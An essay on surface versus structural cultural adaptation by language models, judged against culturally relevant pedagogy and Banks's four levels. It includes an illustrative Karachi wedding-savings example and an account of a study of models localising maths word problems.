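# Surface and structural cultural adaptation in language models, judged by the standards of culturally relevant pedagogy

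## What does culturally relevant pedagogy ask for, and what is a token version of it?

Cultural adaptation means changing a text, lesson or service to suit a particular community. Teachers, translators, advertisers and health workers have long done it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too, and can rewrite a maths exercise for pupils in Lahore or move a bedtime story to Lagos within seconds. Adaptation that goes beyond translation is usually called localisation.

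Surface adaptation changes only the visible details of a text, for example by changing a name, turning dollars into rupees, or swapping a turkey dinner for a biryani. Structural adaptation, which many authors call "deep" adaptation, changes a text's content, reasoning, plot, aims or assumptions to fit a community's circumstances. Surface adaptation is often enough. A sum about the price of apples, for example, may need only a different currency. Surface adaptation becomes token adaptation when the reader needed a structural change.

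Educators have argued about this difference for decades, mostly with American schools in mind. Their best-known account of good adaptation is culturally relevant pedagogy (CRP), which the education researcher Gloria Ladson-Billings set out in 1995. It holds that teaching should produce academic achievement, cultural competence and the ability to criticise the social order. The theory is about human teachers, but we can also use it to judge a machine's adaptations if we are clear about what it requires.

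### The study of eight teachers

Anthropologists had studied the fit between home and school for more than a decade before culturally relevant pedagogy. Ladson-Billings (1995) reviews their results in *Toward a Theory of Culturally Relevant Pedagogy*. In one Hawaiian school, teachers let children use talk-story, a way of conversing common among Native Hawaiian children, in reading lessons, and the children scored higher than predicted on standardised reading tests. Teachers of Native American pupils had more success when classroom talk was closer to the way people talked in pupils' homes. The researchers called such teaching "culturally appropriate", "congruent", "compatible" or "responsive".

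Ladson-Billings objected to the goal, though she did not dispute the gains. All but the last of those labels suggested to her that schools should accommodate pupils' culture to the mainstream, and that success meant fitting children into a hierarchy nobody had questioned. Her companion article, *But That's Just Good Teaching!* (Ladson-Billings, 1995), cites the Native American educator Cornel Pewewardy, who held that schools had put culture into education when they should have put education into the culture.

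Her own research began with successful teachers. In 1988 she started work in a small, low-income, mostly African American elementary school district in Northern California, with fewer than 3,000 pupils. She asked African American parents who attended local churches to name outstanding teachers, and only mothers answered. They looked for respect from the teacher, children's enthusiasm about school, and children's attitudes towards themselves and others. Principals and some colleagues drew up a separate list, considering classroom management, test scores and their own observations. Nine names appeared on both lists. One teacher declined for lack of time, which left eight women, five African American and three White, with 12 to 40 years of experience.

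Each teacher first gave a long interview about her background and her ideas on teaching. Ladson-Billings then visited the classrooms unannounced, on average three days a week for almost two years, taking notes, recording the lessons and talking to the teacher afterwards. She also filmed lessons, and in ten meetings of two to three hours the teachers watched extracts and analysed their own and one another's work. At first she could find no pattern. Some classrooms followed strict routines and others followed whatever the pupils suggested. She eventually found that the teachers had similar beliefs about their pupils, similar ways of arranging relations in the classroom, and a shared view of knowledge as something that teachers and pupils make and question together.

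More pupils in these eight classrooms worked at or above grade level than elsewhere in the district, although as a group they still trailed pupils in middle-class communities. These results are weaker evidence for the theory than they may look, because principals had used test scores to pick the teachers, which partly built good scores into the sample. Ladson-Billings spent two years in these classrooms but did not observe a matching set of ordinary ones. She introduces her three criteria as what a theory of this kind "would necessarily propose to do" and then reports that the teachers met them, so the criteria did not come solely from her field notes. She calls the study a beginning and asks other researchers to repeat it. The study is best read as a careful description of what admired teachers do and a proposal about why it works.

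### Three criteria

The first criterion is academic success. A lesson fails if pupils cannot read, write and calculate at the end of it, however well it fits their home culture. Ladson-Billings writes that "No theory of pedagogy can escape this reality." Making children feel good about themselves does not count as a substitute. In the sixth-grade class of a teacher she calls Margaret Rossi, every pupil studied algebra. Those who did not yet know their basic number facts got calculators, on the theory that they would learn multiplication while solving equations.

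The second requirement, cultural competence, means that pupils keep their own culture while they succeed at school. Earlier studies had found academically successful African American pupils cut off from their peers, and some of these pupils believed they had to stand apart. The teacher Patricia Hilliard used rap to address this problem. Her second-graders brought in and performed lyrics that she and they agreed were inoffensive. Hilliard put the words on an overhead projector, and the class discussed literal and figurative meaning, rhyme scheme, alliteration and onomatopoeia before moving on to conventional poems. According to Ladson-Billings, the children came to understand far more about poetry than the state or the district required.

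The use of rap in Hilliard's lesson is structural because without it there would be nothing to teach with. A worksheet on Wordsworth that mentioned a rapper in one question would work just as well without the mention.

Some material that looks token also passes the test. Gertrude Winston, who had taught for 40 years, invited pupils' parents into her fifth-grade class as visiting experts. One mother, known locally for her sweet potato pies, spent two days teaching a group of children to make them. Food is the stock example of shallow multicultural teaching, and a tasting session alone would have been shallow. But Winston's pupils also wrote reports on George Washington Carver's research on the sweet potato, ran taste tests, devised a marketing plan and looked into how people train as chefs. The project used the pie to teach science, business and writing, and it treated a local parent as an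 authority on something the school valued.

The third criterion is that pupils learn to recognise and criticise social inequality. Ladson-Billings gives the example of a class whose community had an abandoned shopping centre that attracted drug dealing. The pupils searched the county's historical archives, interviewed long-term residents, ran surveys and heard guest speakers. They then drew up a land-use plan for the site and presented it to the city council and the planning commission. Their teacher worried that too many of them thought success meant moving away, and she wanted them to think about rebuilding the community instead. The project changed the purpose of the lesson as well as its content, which adding a local street name to an exercise on percentages could not have done.

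In an interview with the journalist Madeline Will (*What Should Culturally Relevant Teaching Look Like Today?*, 2022), Ladson-Billings called critical consciousness the "most-ignored" of the three components. She described it as the "so what" of a lesson, meaning how pupils can use what they learn to address problems they face. She distinguished it from partisanship, saying that pupils should be able to defend their beliefs whether or not the teacher shares them.

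In the 1990s, audiences often told Ladson-Billings that culturally relevant pedagogy (CRP) was just good teaching. She agreed, and asked why so little of it reached African American children. Her reply is fair, but it leaves a problem for anyone who wants to use CRP as a measure. High expectations and hard questions would improve a lesson in any community, so a good result alone doesn't show how much the cultural fit contributed.

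### Banks's four levels

Ladson-Billings's 1995 articles describe strong practice at length but weak versions only briefly. James Banks, a specialist in multicultural education, had already ranked them in *Approaches to Multicultural Curriculum Reform* (1989). It describes four levels at which American schools bring ethnic content into the curriculum (contributions, additive, transformation and social action), ranked by how much of the curriculum's structure changes. The Montgomery bus boycott, which began in December 1955 when Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, refused to ride the city's segregated buses, can illustrate each level.

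At the contributions level, pupils learn during Black History Month that Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat, and the rest of the year's history course stays the same. Banks calls one variant of this level "Heroes and Holidays" because ethnic content appears only on special days. A later book chapter by Banks, also titled *Approaches to Multicultural Curriculum Reform*, adds foods, dances, music and artefacts, which pupils study with little attention to what they mean to the people who use them. The chapter gives Parks as an example of a hero whose importance pupils miss if they don't also learn about the institutional racism of the time.

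Banks does not give an additive version of the boycott lesson, but by his definition a teacher could add a week on the boycott, perhaps with a film, and leave the rest of the course unchanged. Pupils would know more but still see the event as the textbook presents it: Parks was tired after work, she stayed in her seat, and her arrest set off a protest. Banks's own example of the problem with the additive level is a fifth-grade unit on "The Westward Movement" to which a teacher adds material on the Lakota Sioux. The Lakota already lived in the West, so Banks suggests that from their point of view the unit might be called "The Invasion from the East".

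Banks himself wrote the third-level version of the boycott lesson, in *Transforming the Mainstream Curriculum* (1994). Pupils compare the textbook account with memoirs by two women who took part, Rosa Parks and Jo Ann Gibson Robinson. Parks denies that she stayed in her seat because she was tired from work, and writes that "the only tired I was, was tired of giving in." Robinson, a professor of English, led the Women's Political Council, a group of Black professional women in the city. The council had received more than 30 complaints about bus drivers in 1953, had made no progress with city leaders, and had planned a boycott and waited for the right moment. Police had arrested two teenagers, Claudette Colvin and Mary Louise Smith, after similar incidents earlier in 1955. When Parks was arrested, Robinson and a few helpers worked through the night at Robinson's college to print tens of thousands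 of leaflets. Pupils who have read this can see the boycott as a campaign organised by women whom most textbooks leave out, and they have a reason to ask how the textbook came to give a different account.

The social action level includes everything in the transformation level and adds a decision for pupils to make. Banks's model unit opens with a question about how to reduce prejudice in the pupils' own school. The pupils gather information, examine their own values, weigh possible actions and choose what, if anything, to do. A boycott unit with the same structure might end with pupils recording how the local bus company treats its passengers and presenting their findings to the company. The shopping-centre project also belongs at this level.

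The important break is between the second level and the third, and it does not depend on how much cultural material a lesson contains. A long unit can still be additive, while a single well-chosen memoir can be enough to change the viewpoint. Banks sees some value in the lower levels. Teachers who know little about the cultures can use them easily, they meet a real wish in ethnic communities to see their own heroes in the curriculum, and a school can use them as a first step. But he also thinks that the contributions level often trivialises cultures and reinforces stereotypes, meaning generalised beliefs about a group that people apply to its members whether or not they fit. He bases this on the lessons' focus on what is strange and exotic, and does not offer measurements of pupils' beliefs.

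### Surface and deep

Another source of the vocabulary of surface and depth is Zaretta Hammond's book for teachers, *Culturally Responsive Teaching and the Brain* (2015). Hammond divides culture into three levels by how visible they are and how strongly people react when someone disturbs them.

Hammond describes three levels of culture. Surface culture includes food, dress, music and holidays. It carries little emotional charge, so changes to it cause little anxiety. Shallow culture, the next level down, consists of the unspoken rules of everyday dealings, such as those about courtesy, behaviour towards elders, time, personal space and eye contact. Breaking these rules causes mistrust and offence. Deep culture consists of tacit knowledge and unconscious assumptions, including ideas of good and bad, of health, and of whether people get on by competing or by cooperating. Challenges at this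 level can produce culture shock. In a passage reproduced in teaching material hosted by BCcampus, Hammond compares culture to a tree, with surface culture as the fruit, shallow culture as the trunk and branches, and deep culture as the roots.

The middle level is easy to overlook but matters a good deal for written exercises. Suppose a word problem has a girl correct her grandfather's arithmetic in front of guests. Even if her name and the dishes on the table fit the family's culture, the scene would bother a family in which children do not correct their elders.

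Hammond's levels describe culture, however, and do not directly measure the quality of a lesson. Music sits at the surface of her tree, yet Hilliard's teaching relied entirely on rap. A writer can also handle deep culture in a stereotyped way. Hammond's own text comes close to this when it describes many communities of colour as primed to learn through story, art, movement and music. That claim concerns deep culture, but it still generalises about a very large number of people.

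A second source is a public health paper, *Cultural sensitivity in public health* (1999), in which Ken Resnicow and colleagues set out to define cultural sensitivity, a term health researchers used constantly but seldom explained. They gave it two dimensions. Surface structure means matching a programme's materials and messages to observable characteristics of its audience, by using the people, places, language, music, food and clothing they know and prefer. Deep structure means building in the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that influence the behaviour the programme is meant to change.

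For example, a surface adaptation of a leaflet on cutting down salt has familiar faces in the photographs and local dishes in the recipes. A deep adaptation would start from the reasons people in that community eat as they do, such as who cooks, what the nearby shops sell and what a guest would think of an unsalted meal. Resnicow and colleagues expected surface structure to make people more willing to accept a message, and deep structure to make the message matter to them. They left open whether culturally sensitive programmes change health, and later trials took up that question by comparing surface and deep versions.

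This definition differs from the educators' schemes in two ways. It does not treat surface adaptation as a fault, since surface adaptation has its own function, and it counts as deep only the forces that bear on one particular behaviour. A profound fact about a community's religion may have no bearing on how much salt people eat. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts* (Movsisyan, Arnold and colleagues, 2019), a review of 35 sets of guidance on moving health programmes from one setting to another, describes Resnicow's surface and deep adaptation as degrees of modification. That makes deep adaptation sound like a larger amount of surface adaptation, whereas the original definition points to a difference in kind between how a message looks and what it takes into account.

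Later writers often combine these schemes under Ladson-Billings's name, but her main 1995 article does not divide culture into surface and deep. It does object to "add on" versions of multicultural education that make pupils look exotic, which is close to Banks's criticism of his lower levels. In the companion piece, she writes of going beyond "surface features", but she means features of teaching strategies and is explaining how she found common ground among eight teachers whose methods looked so different. ASCD's *What We Can Learn from Multicultural Education Research*, an article usually credited to her, says that committed teachers cannot be satisfied with "superficial celebrations of heroes and holidays". In a more recent essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she argues for "more than curricular changes". She shares the objection to superficial versions, but the levels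 come from Banks and the layers of culture from Hammond and Resnicow. Her own three criteria concern what pupils gain, whichever layer of culture a teacher draws on.

### How schools misused the theory

By 2014 CRP was a standard term in American teacher education, but its author, Ladson-Billings, no longer recognised much of what was called CRP. In *Culturally Relevant Pedagogy 2.0* (2014), she describes teachers who add some books about people of colour, hold a classroom celebration of Kwanzaa (an African American holiday) or put up "diverse" images, and whose classes then count as culturally relevant. She calls this a distortion and corruption of her ideas. These changes are token adaptation because a teacher can make any of them without changing the teaching.

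Her second criticism is subtler and concerns better teachers. In classrooms she continued to visit, she met teachers who believed in their pupils and looked for cultural examples and analogies as they taught the prescribed curriculum. They rarely asked pupils to think critically about policies that affected their lives, such as school closures, gun laws, rising imprisonment or even whether to have school uniforms. These teachers did far more than hold a Kwanzaa party, but they used cultural knowledge to explain the lesson and did not change the purpose the curriculum had set for it. Adaptation can therefore stop at several points, and on her evidence it most often stops before changing the lesson's aims.

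She also objected to treating culture as static. The upper Midwest has three generations of Hmong, a people from Southeast Asia. The oldest grew up in Laos. The next were born in Laos but grew up in places such as Thailand on the way to the United States. The youngest were born in the United States and identify as both American and Hmong American. A lesson adapted for "Hmong culture" in general might suit the grandparents but not the students.

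Two years earlier, Django Paris (2012) had made a related point in *Culturally Sustaining Pedagogy*. He credited Ladson-Billings with laying the groundwork but doubted that the terms "relevant" and "responsive" went far enough. A lesson can be relevant to a pupil's language without helping to keep that language alive. Paris proposed "culturally sustaining" pedagogy, which would help young people maintain the languages and practices of their communities while also giving them access to the dominant ones. He also warned against tying practices too closely to ethnic groups. For example, young Latinos and Pacific Islanders in American cities use African American Language and take part in hip-hop, and some of their African American neighbours use Spanish.

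Paris also quotes a distinction by the linguist H. Samy Alim that raises doubts about the most famous CRP lesson. Alim separates a curriculum based in pupils' linguistic and cultural reality from one that uses their culture to teach them the accepted canon. Hilliard's class began with rap and went on to conventional poetry. Alim would want more from the lesson if the rap was only a bridge to that poetry, but it would meet his standard if the children also came to see rap as poetry worth analysing. Ladson-Billings's account partly supports the second reading, since the class treated the lyrics as serious texts, but the measure of success she reports is the official poetry curriculum. The lesson can therefore look structural in its method but conventional in its aim, even though nearly everyone accepts it as an example of structural adaptation.

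Ladson-Billings welcomed the revision and compared it to a remix, which builds on an original without implying that the original was faulty. She did so partly because she had recently been teaching with First Wave, a University of Wisconsin–Madison programme that gives scholarships to spoken-word and hip-hop artists, and its students had shown her how much of culture young people make themselves. She told Will in 2022 that her original research, done in elementary classrooms, had missed the influence of youth culture. She also liked the newer work's attention to mixed and shifting identities and its concern with Indigenous languages that schools might help to restore. But she warned its proponents that they would have to guard their term, because schools had quickly lost the idea behind hers while keeping the name.

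A teacher who adapts a lesson usually knows the class, whereas a language model has only the text it is given and may localise for several reasons. The simplest is that someone asks it to. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Parisa Suchdev and Juniper Lovato instructed three models to translate and culturally adapt mathematics word problems for readers of seven languages in India, Pakistan and Italy, so the instructions specified both the task and the audience. A model may also respond to the language of the prompt, answering a question in Bengali with Bengali names and prices in a local currency even though nobody mentioned a country. Or it may infer something about the user from a surname, a town or a school system mentioned earlier in the conversation. In the last two cases, the model can get the audience wrong before it adapts anything. Bengali is a language of both Bangladesh and India,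 so a model that assumes one of them can produce a thoroughly adapted answer for the wrong country.

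## What does the classroom distinction predict about a language model?

Extending the educators' distinction to language models is a guess, useful only if evidence could disprove it. If models adapt texts the way weak multicultural lessons adapted the curriculum, five predictions follow. They are inferences from the educators' work, but none of the educators made them.

1. When a model adapts a text for a community, visible details change but the organisation of the text stays the same.
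2. The same few details recur across many answers for that community.
3. The details match outsiders' stereotypes of the community better than they match its members' own priorities.
4. Asking the model for more culture adds details and leaves the structure alone.
5. Tests that count cultural details give high scores to token answers.

The main reason to expect a similar pattern in language models is that surface changes are convenient, which Banks counted among the attractions of his lower levels. A teacher can add a hero or a holiday to an existing course without changing the rest of it, and a model can add a local name to its usual answer in the same way. Changing the advice itself is harder because it requires knowledge of how people in the community live and judgement about which facts matter to the request.

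### Saving for a wedding in Karachi

Suppose a parent in Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, asks a chatbot how to save for a daughter's wedding. Both answers below are fictional. A surface adaptation might read:

> Congratulations to your family! Start by setting a budget. If you need Rs 2,000,000 in five years, put about Rs 33,500 a month into a high-yield savings account and automate the transfer on payday. Trim small luxuries, such as weekend nihari on Burns Road, and keep a separate emergency fund. By the time your guests sit down to their biryani, you will have paid for Ayesha's big day in full.

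With dollars, brunch and a daughter named Emily, the same answer would suit a parent in Cleveland. A structural adaptation would start somewhere else:

> I'd start by finding out which costs will fall to you, because families differ over who pays for the events, the furniture and the jewellery. If you already belong to a committee you trust, you could ask for a turn shortly before the wedding. Twenty members paying Rs 25,000 a month would give you Rs 500,000 when your turn comes, with no return on top, and you could lose money if someone stops paying. If you plan to give jewellery, buying a little gold each year spreads the cost, though its price can fall. For the rest, you could compare a conventional savings account, which pays interest, with an Islamic one, which pays a share of profits, and check both rates against inflation. When is the wedding likely to be, and do you have a preference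 about interest?

"Committee" is the Pakistani word for a rotating savings group. Members each pay in a fixed sum at regular intervals and take turns receiving the whole pot. Karandaaz's *Mobile Wallets* explains that members decide whose turn it is by a draw or by agreement, and that the groups are particularly popular with women. The newspaper Dawn reports that young adults use them to save for marriage. According to *The Challenge of Low Savings in Pakistan*, by the State Bank of Pakistan, 37% of people in a 2021 survey used a committee, while 18% used a financial institution or a mobile wallet. The bank calculates that deposits mostly lost value after inflation between 2015 and 2025, while gold did better. The savings account in the surface answer would have lost purchasing power over much of that decade.

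Which family pays can completely change the savings target, and the custom differs between communities that all live in Karachi. According to a Dawn article on dowry, the bride's family among Punjabi and Urdu speakers traditionally provides furniture, crockery, electronic goods and gifts for the in-laws, and some Memon families add a flat or a house, though these practices are neither standardised nor compulsory. Among Pashtuns and Baloch, custom requires the groom's family to pay for almost everything.

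A structural answer can also go badly wrong. A model trained on text about Pakistanis who avoid interest on religious grounds might offer this parent only Islamic accounts, even though the name of a city doesn't show how observant the parent is. In surveys that the State Bank of Pakistan cites, 7.5% of respondents in 2015 had religious reservations about conventional banking products, 13% in 2021 gave religious concerns as a reason for staying out of the banking system, and 35% in 2025 saved informally because of such concerns. The questions differed too much for the figures to form a trend, but none of them shows a majority. Islamic banking held 29.2% of the country's deposits in June 2026, according to the State Bank of Pakistan's *Islamic Banking Bulletin* (2026), but that is a share of money, not people, and some savers may use a conventional bank reluctantly.

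The options may also change before the wedding. The editorial *Islamic banking* in Dawn (2026) discusses a roadmap for eliminating riba, usually translated as interest, from Pakistan's financial system starting in 2028. Bilal reports in *Pakistan Plans Full Shift To Islamic, Interest-Free Financing From 2028* (2026) that, from that year, federal and provincial governments will raise all new financing through instruments that comply with Islamic law. If the daughter is six, advice that compares accounts with and without interest could be out of date long before she marries.

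Models do make this kind of assumption about users. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used classifiers to predict a user's group from a model's internal state in conversations where users never stated their background. For Gemma, the classifier's accuracy for "Asian" was 98.8% when the conversation contained stereotypical content and 7.4% when it did not. The effect was much weaker in Llama, where accuracy reached 24.6% by the end of the conversation.

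Mistakes of this kind matter more than mentioning the wrong dish because they can be harder to notice. A parent who dislikes nihari can ignore the remark about Burns Road, but may never notice that the answer left out a conventional account they would have preferred.

### What would refute each prediction

Each prediction can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, a model could choose varied details that readers in Karachi enjoy and still give them the same savings plan as everyone else.

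Prediction 1 would fail if answers for different communities still differed with every name, place, dish and currency removed. Readers from Karachi could then try to pick out the answer meant for them. The differences would have to be larger than those between two answers for the same community, because a model rarely writes the same text twice. *DIWALI* (2025), a study of adapting texts for Indian readers, offers some early support for the prediction. A manual reading of output from three small open models found that they often replaced individual items without connecting them to a fitting scenario. In one Llama text, the scenario of selling CDs stayed as it was. Larger and newer models may do better.

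To test prediction 2, researchers can measure the variety of details as entropy, in bits. If a model uses detail *i* in a share *p*ᵢ of cases, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. A model that used 16 wedding dishes equally often would have an entropy of 4 bits. A model that used biryani in nine stories out of ten, and always the same other dish in the tenth, would have about 0.47 bits. The prediction fails if the model's entropy is as high as that of comparable texts by people from the community. The comparison with human texts is necessary because real wedding menus also repeat dishes.

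Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) make the theoretical case for prediction 3 in *Culture is Not Trivia*. They conclude that collections of cultural facts extracted from online discussions about cultures can only capture stereotypes. For example, many people in the American Midwest say "pop" where other Americans say "soda", but the belief that they do is a separate piece of culture, and such beliefs can outlive the habits behind them. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that grew out of the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities. A collection of remarks about a group therefore records what the writers believe about it and misses whatever nobody thinks to mention.

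This argument does not establish what a language model does, because models also train on text that members of a community write for one another about subjects other than their culture. A complaint about a cousin who stopped paying into a savings committee contains cultural knowledge even though it is not about Pakistani culture. To test the prediction, researchers could ask many members of a community and many outsiders what matters at a wedding, then compare both lists with the details a model includes when it describes one. The prediction fails if the model's details match the members' list at least as well as they match the outsiders' list.

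Prediction 4 applies when a user reads a disappointing draft and asks the chatbot to make it more Pakistani. The prediction holds if the new draft only gains a henna ceremony, and fails if it reorganises the advice, for instance around committees and the question of who pays. Evidence that might count against it comes from Luther and Brown (2025), who gave eight models an international survey of values in *The American Ghost in the Machine*. Most favoured the United States when no instruction named a culture, but seven of the eight moved closer to the expected culture when the instructions named one. Naming a culture can therefore change more than names and dishes, but the result leaves the prediction open because a survey answer has no plan or plot to reorganise. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) offers some support for the prediction, citing research on emotional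 support in which simple role-play prompts may not have been enough to produce cultural sensitivity.

Prediction 5 is that a test that counts local names, places, dishes and currencies will rank answers differently from people in the community who judge which answer would help them. Such a test would count five in the surface answer about the wedding (Ayesha, Burns Road, nihari, biryani and rupees) and only one in the structural answer. The prediction fails if, over many requests, the two rankings are the same.

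### Where the analogy is weak

The criteria of culturally relevant pedagogy concern what happens to pupils over months and years. Most studies of language models evaluate a single text, and even an excellent text cannot show whether the parent in Karachi saved enough. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026) is a partial exception. It followed six open models through repeated encounters in a simulated setting with five cultures. An external memory helped the models pick up cultural norms, and it helped more when they consolidated their experience after each session than when they adapted after every turn. But these are changes in the model, while Ladson-Billings's criteria concern changes in the learner. Banks's levels are easier to apply to language models because they grade the content of a curriculum, much of which is text.

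A teacher also knows the class. Gertrude Winston could invite a particular mother to teach her pupils about sweet potato pie, but a model often has only the name of a country to work from, and so do many of the people who test it. Zhou and colleagues examined 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 on culture in language technology. Of these, 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture, and 28% acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture variation within groups. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen (2024), in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP*, surveyed 127 publications and found that most relied on standard languages or national borders. According to *Don't Box Me In* (2026), methods for adapting models typically treat culture as static, and Ladson-Billings objected to the same thing in lessons on "Hmong culture".

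A test that supplies only the word "Pakistan" therefore leaves out most of what a good teacher would use, so a poor result may be partly due to the test. The model can get some of this information by asking a question, as in the structural answer. A teacher can also supply it. *LLMs to Support K-12 Teachers in Culturally Relevant Pedagogy* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that teachers use to adapt lessons about AI to their pupils' cultural contexts. The tool made teachers more confident about finding places for culturally responsive changes and about making them, but this doesn't show that pupils learned more.

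The third criterion, learning to criticise the social order, has no obvious counterpart in many requests, such as one for a recipe in metric units. The wedding question is harder. Dawn calls dowry a curse when it determines whether a woman can marry at all, and saying so might help a parent under pressure from the other family, or offend one who only wanted to know about savings. A teacher who has known a class for months can judge when to raise such a subject, but a model answering a stranger's first message usually can't. None of the five predictions covers this criterion, so a model's answers could refute all five and still fall short of culturally relevant pedagogy.

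Zhou and colleagues also doubt that general cultural competence is the right goal for much of this work. They recommend localisation for a defined use and audience, which requires developers to say how much adaptation they want. A recipe app might suggest local substitutes for ingredients, while a health chatbot might do better to adapt less than to risk stereotyping a patient. For an image generator, showing the right banknotes is enough. A missing structural change counts against a model only if the request called for one, and evaluators should decide whether it did before they see the answers.

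### Three rival explanations

Even if all five predictions hold, the cause may have little to do with culture. For example, models may write similar text for everyone. A chatbot that gives the same savings plan to a nurse with a steady salary and a fisherman with an irregular income may well give the same plan to users in Karachi and Cleveland. Luther and Brown's finding that most models lean towards American values by default fits this explanation, though it concerns values and not how models organise a text. Researchers can test the explanation by varying something other than culture, such as the parent's income or the time left before the wedding. If the plan changes with those facts but not with the community, a tendency to write similar text for everyone cannot be the whole explanation.

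A model may also keep the structure because the task requires it. A teacher who asks for a localised maths exercise usually wants the maths to stay the same. *DIWALI* holds that good adaptation must stay faithful to the source text while resonating with its new readers. Comparing rewriting tasks with open questions would help test this explanation, as would telling the model that it may change the scenario. The wedding question has no source text, so the need for fidelity could not justify a token answer to it.

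Or the model may lack the facts. Researchers can check by asking it what a committee is and who usually pays for a Pashtun wedding. If it answers correctly but leaves both facts out of its savings advice, missing knowledge doesn't explain the omission. *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* found a similar gap in smaller models, which could infer a norm without acting on it. Putting the facts into the prompt is a weaker test on its own, because a better answer could mean either that the model lacked the facts or that it had them but didn't use them until prompted.

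## When models adapt maths problems for other countries, what do they change?

Suchdev and Lovato cite a RAND survey in which 53% of English, maths and science teachers reported using AI for planning or teaching in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier. Word problems are convenient to study because they are short and full of names, prices and foods, and a researcher can compare an adapted version with the original detail by detail.

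Suchdev and Lovato made such a comparison in June 2026. They took 60 problems from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 English maths word problems for schoolchildren, used to test models' reasoning. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each adapted every problem into seven languages, producing 1,260 translations: Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi for pupils in India, Urdu and Sindhi for Pakistan, and Italian and Sicilian for Italy. The researchers prompted each model to act as an elementary school maths teacher in the country concerned, translate the problem and fit it to the cultural context of pupils there. They let the model choose what to change.

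The researchers marked 309 details in the English problems, including people, foods, workplaces and units of measurement, and followed each into its 21 adapted versions, which gave 6,489 pairs. GPT-4.1 suggested where each detail had gone. A human annotator then checked the match and gave it one of five labels:

- *Preserved*: the translation keeps the same detail.
- *Localised*: a local equivalent of the same kind replaces it.
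- *Generalised*: a vaguer term of the same kind replaces it.
- *Type changed*: a different kind of thing replaces it.
- *Missing*: the translation leaves it out.

In one problem the tooth fairy pays a girl called Sharon for her teeth. Claude's Sicilian version renamed Sharon as Carmela and replaced the dollar sign with the word "euro", and the annotator labelled both changes as localised. It kept the tooth fairy, as *Fatina di li denti*. The currency change also counts as a change of type because a word replaced a symbol, so a type change can be as superficial as a new name.

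### Names and currencies change, roles and events stay

For each kind of detail, Suchdev and Lovato summarised the labels as an adaptation balance, the share of cases that models localised minus the share that they preserved. The balance runs from −1 (always preserved) to +1 (always localised).

| Kind of detail | Cases | Localised | Preserved | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency names | 105 | 94% | 0% | 0.943 |
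| Personal names | 1,176 | 96% | 4% | 0.916 |
| Food items | 126 | 87% | 8% | 0.786 |
| Units of measurement | 336 | 38% | 45% | −0.062 |
| Life events (such as weddings) | 105 | 4% | 93% | −0.895 |
| Participant roles (such as "student") | 105 | 1% | 99% | −0.980 |

The balance for units of measurement is near zero because models localised them about as often as they preserved them. Cooking methods have a balance of exactly zero because models did neither in any of the 63 cases, and instead generalised the method, changed its type or dropped it.

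Suchdev and Lovato conclude that the models worked almost entirely on what Hammond calls surface culture. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Pakistan, India and Italy all have students and weddings, so a good teacher would usually keep those words too. Most of the details that the models localised are names and currencies, which differ from country to country, while most of those they preserved are ordinary nouns that translate easily, so a careful human translator might make much the same choices.

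The researchers' main example of a deeper feature that models neglect is the name of a pupil's school year. They report that models always preserved terms such as "third-graders", although pupils attend "Class 3" in Pakistan, "Standard 3" in India and "terza elementare" in Italy. This claim is hard to check because the published tables have no separate row for these terms. It is consistent with the figures for participant roles, but models preserved types of class in only 36% of cases. Replacing "third-graders" with "Class 3" would also be a surface change, since the story and the sum would stay the same.

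### How much variety disappears

The second prediction was that the same few details would recur. Suchdev and Lovato tested this with entropy. Suppose that ten English problems use ten different names. Each name has a share of one tenth, and the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If a model's translations of those problems use only three names, five, three and two times, the entropy is

−(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 ≈ 1.49 bits.

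Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common names that would have the same variety, which is ten for the English problems and 2.8 for the translations.

The researchers translated the models' choices back into English with Google Translate and compared their entropy before and after adaptation in 26 broad categories. Average entropy across the categories fell for all 21 pairs of language and model. The mean fall was 0.206 bits, ranging from 0.062 bits for Gemini in Sicilian to 0.296 bits for Gemini in Hindi.

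Small samples make entropy look lower than it is, so Suchdev and Lovato repeated the calculation with the Miller–Madow correction. This adds (*k* − 1)/(2*n*) to an entropy measured in natural units, where *k* is the number of different values and *n* the number of observations. In the example with ten names, the correction adds more to the English list than to the translations, so the gap grows from 1.84 to 2.34 bits. In the study, it increased the mean drop in entropy to 0.250 bits, and all 21 differences stayed negative.

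The 95% confidence intervals lie entirely below zero for 19 of the 21 pairs, all except Gemini's Italian and Sicilian translations. The researchers calculated them by repeatedly resampling the 26 categories, so the intervals show how much the average depends on which categories are included. They don't measure how much it would change with 60 different problems or a second run of the same models.

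Personal names account for about half of the mean fall in entropy across the 26 categories. Their entropy fell by 2.64 bits, equivalent to cutting a set of equally common names to about a sixth of its size. Entropy in the other 25 categories fell by only about 0.11 bits on average.

Some of those smaller drops may have little to do with culture. Life events had the second-largest drop, 0.59 bits, but models preserved them in 93% of cases, so adaptation is unlikely to have caused most of it. A likelier cause is translation into another language and back, which can merge two English near-synonyms into one word. The drop for currency was about 0.9 bits in Urdu and Sindhi, but a drop there can be correct because prices in Pakistan are in rupees. The evidence for the second prediction is therefore strong for names but weak for most other details.

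Even for names, the comparison is only with the English originals. A proper test of the prediction would compare the models' versions with problems written by Pakistani, Indian or Italian teachers. The models were also at a disadvantage because each prompt contained only one problem, so a model had no record of the names it had used in the other 59. A teacher writing a whole worksheet would notice using the name Sofia four times.

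Models also reuse names when nobody asks for localisation. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if the model had picked evenly from 14 names. This supports the rival explanation that models write similar text for everyone.

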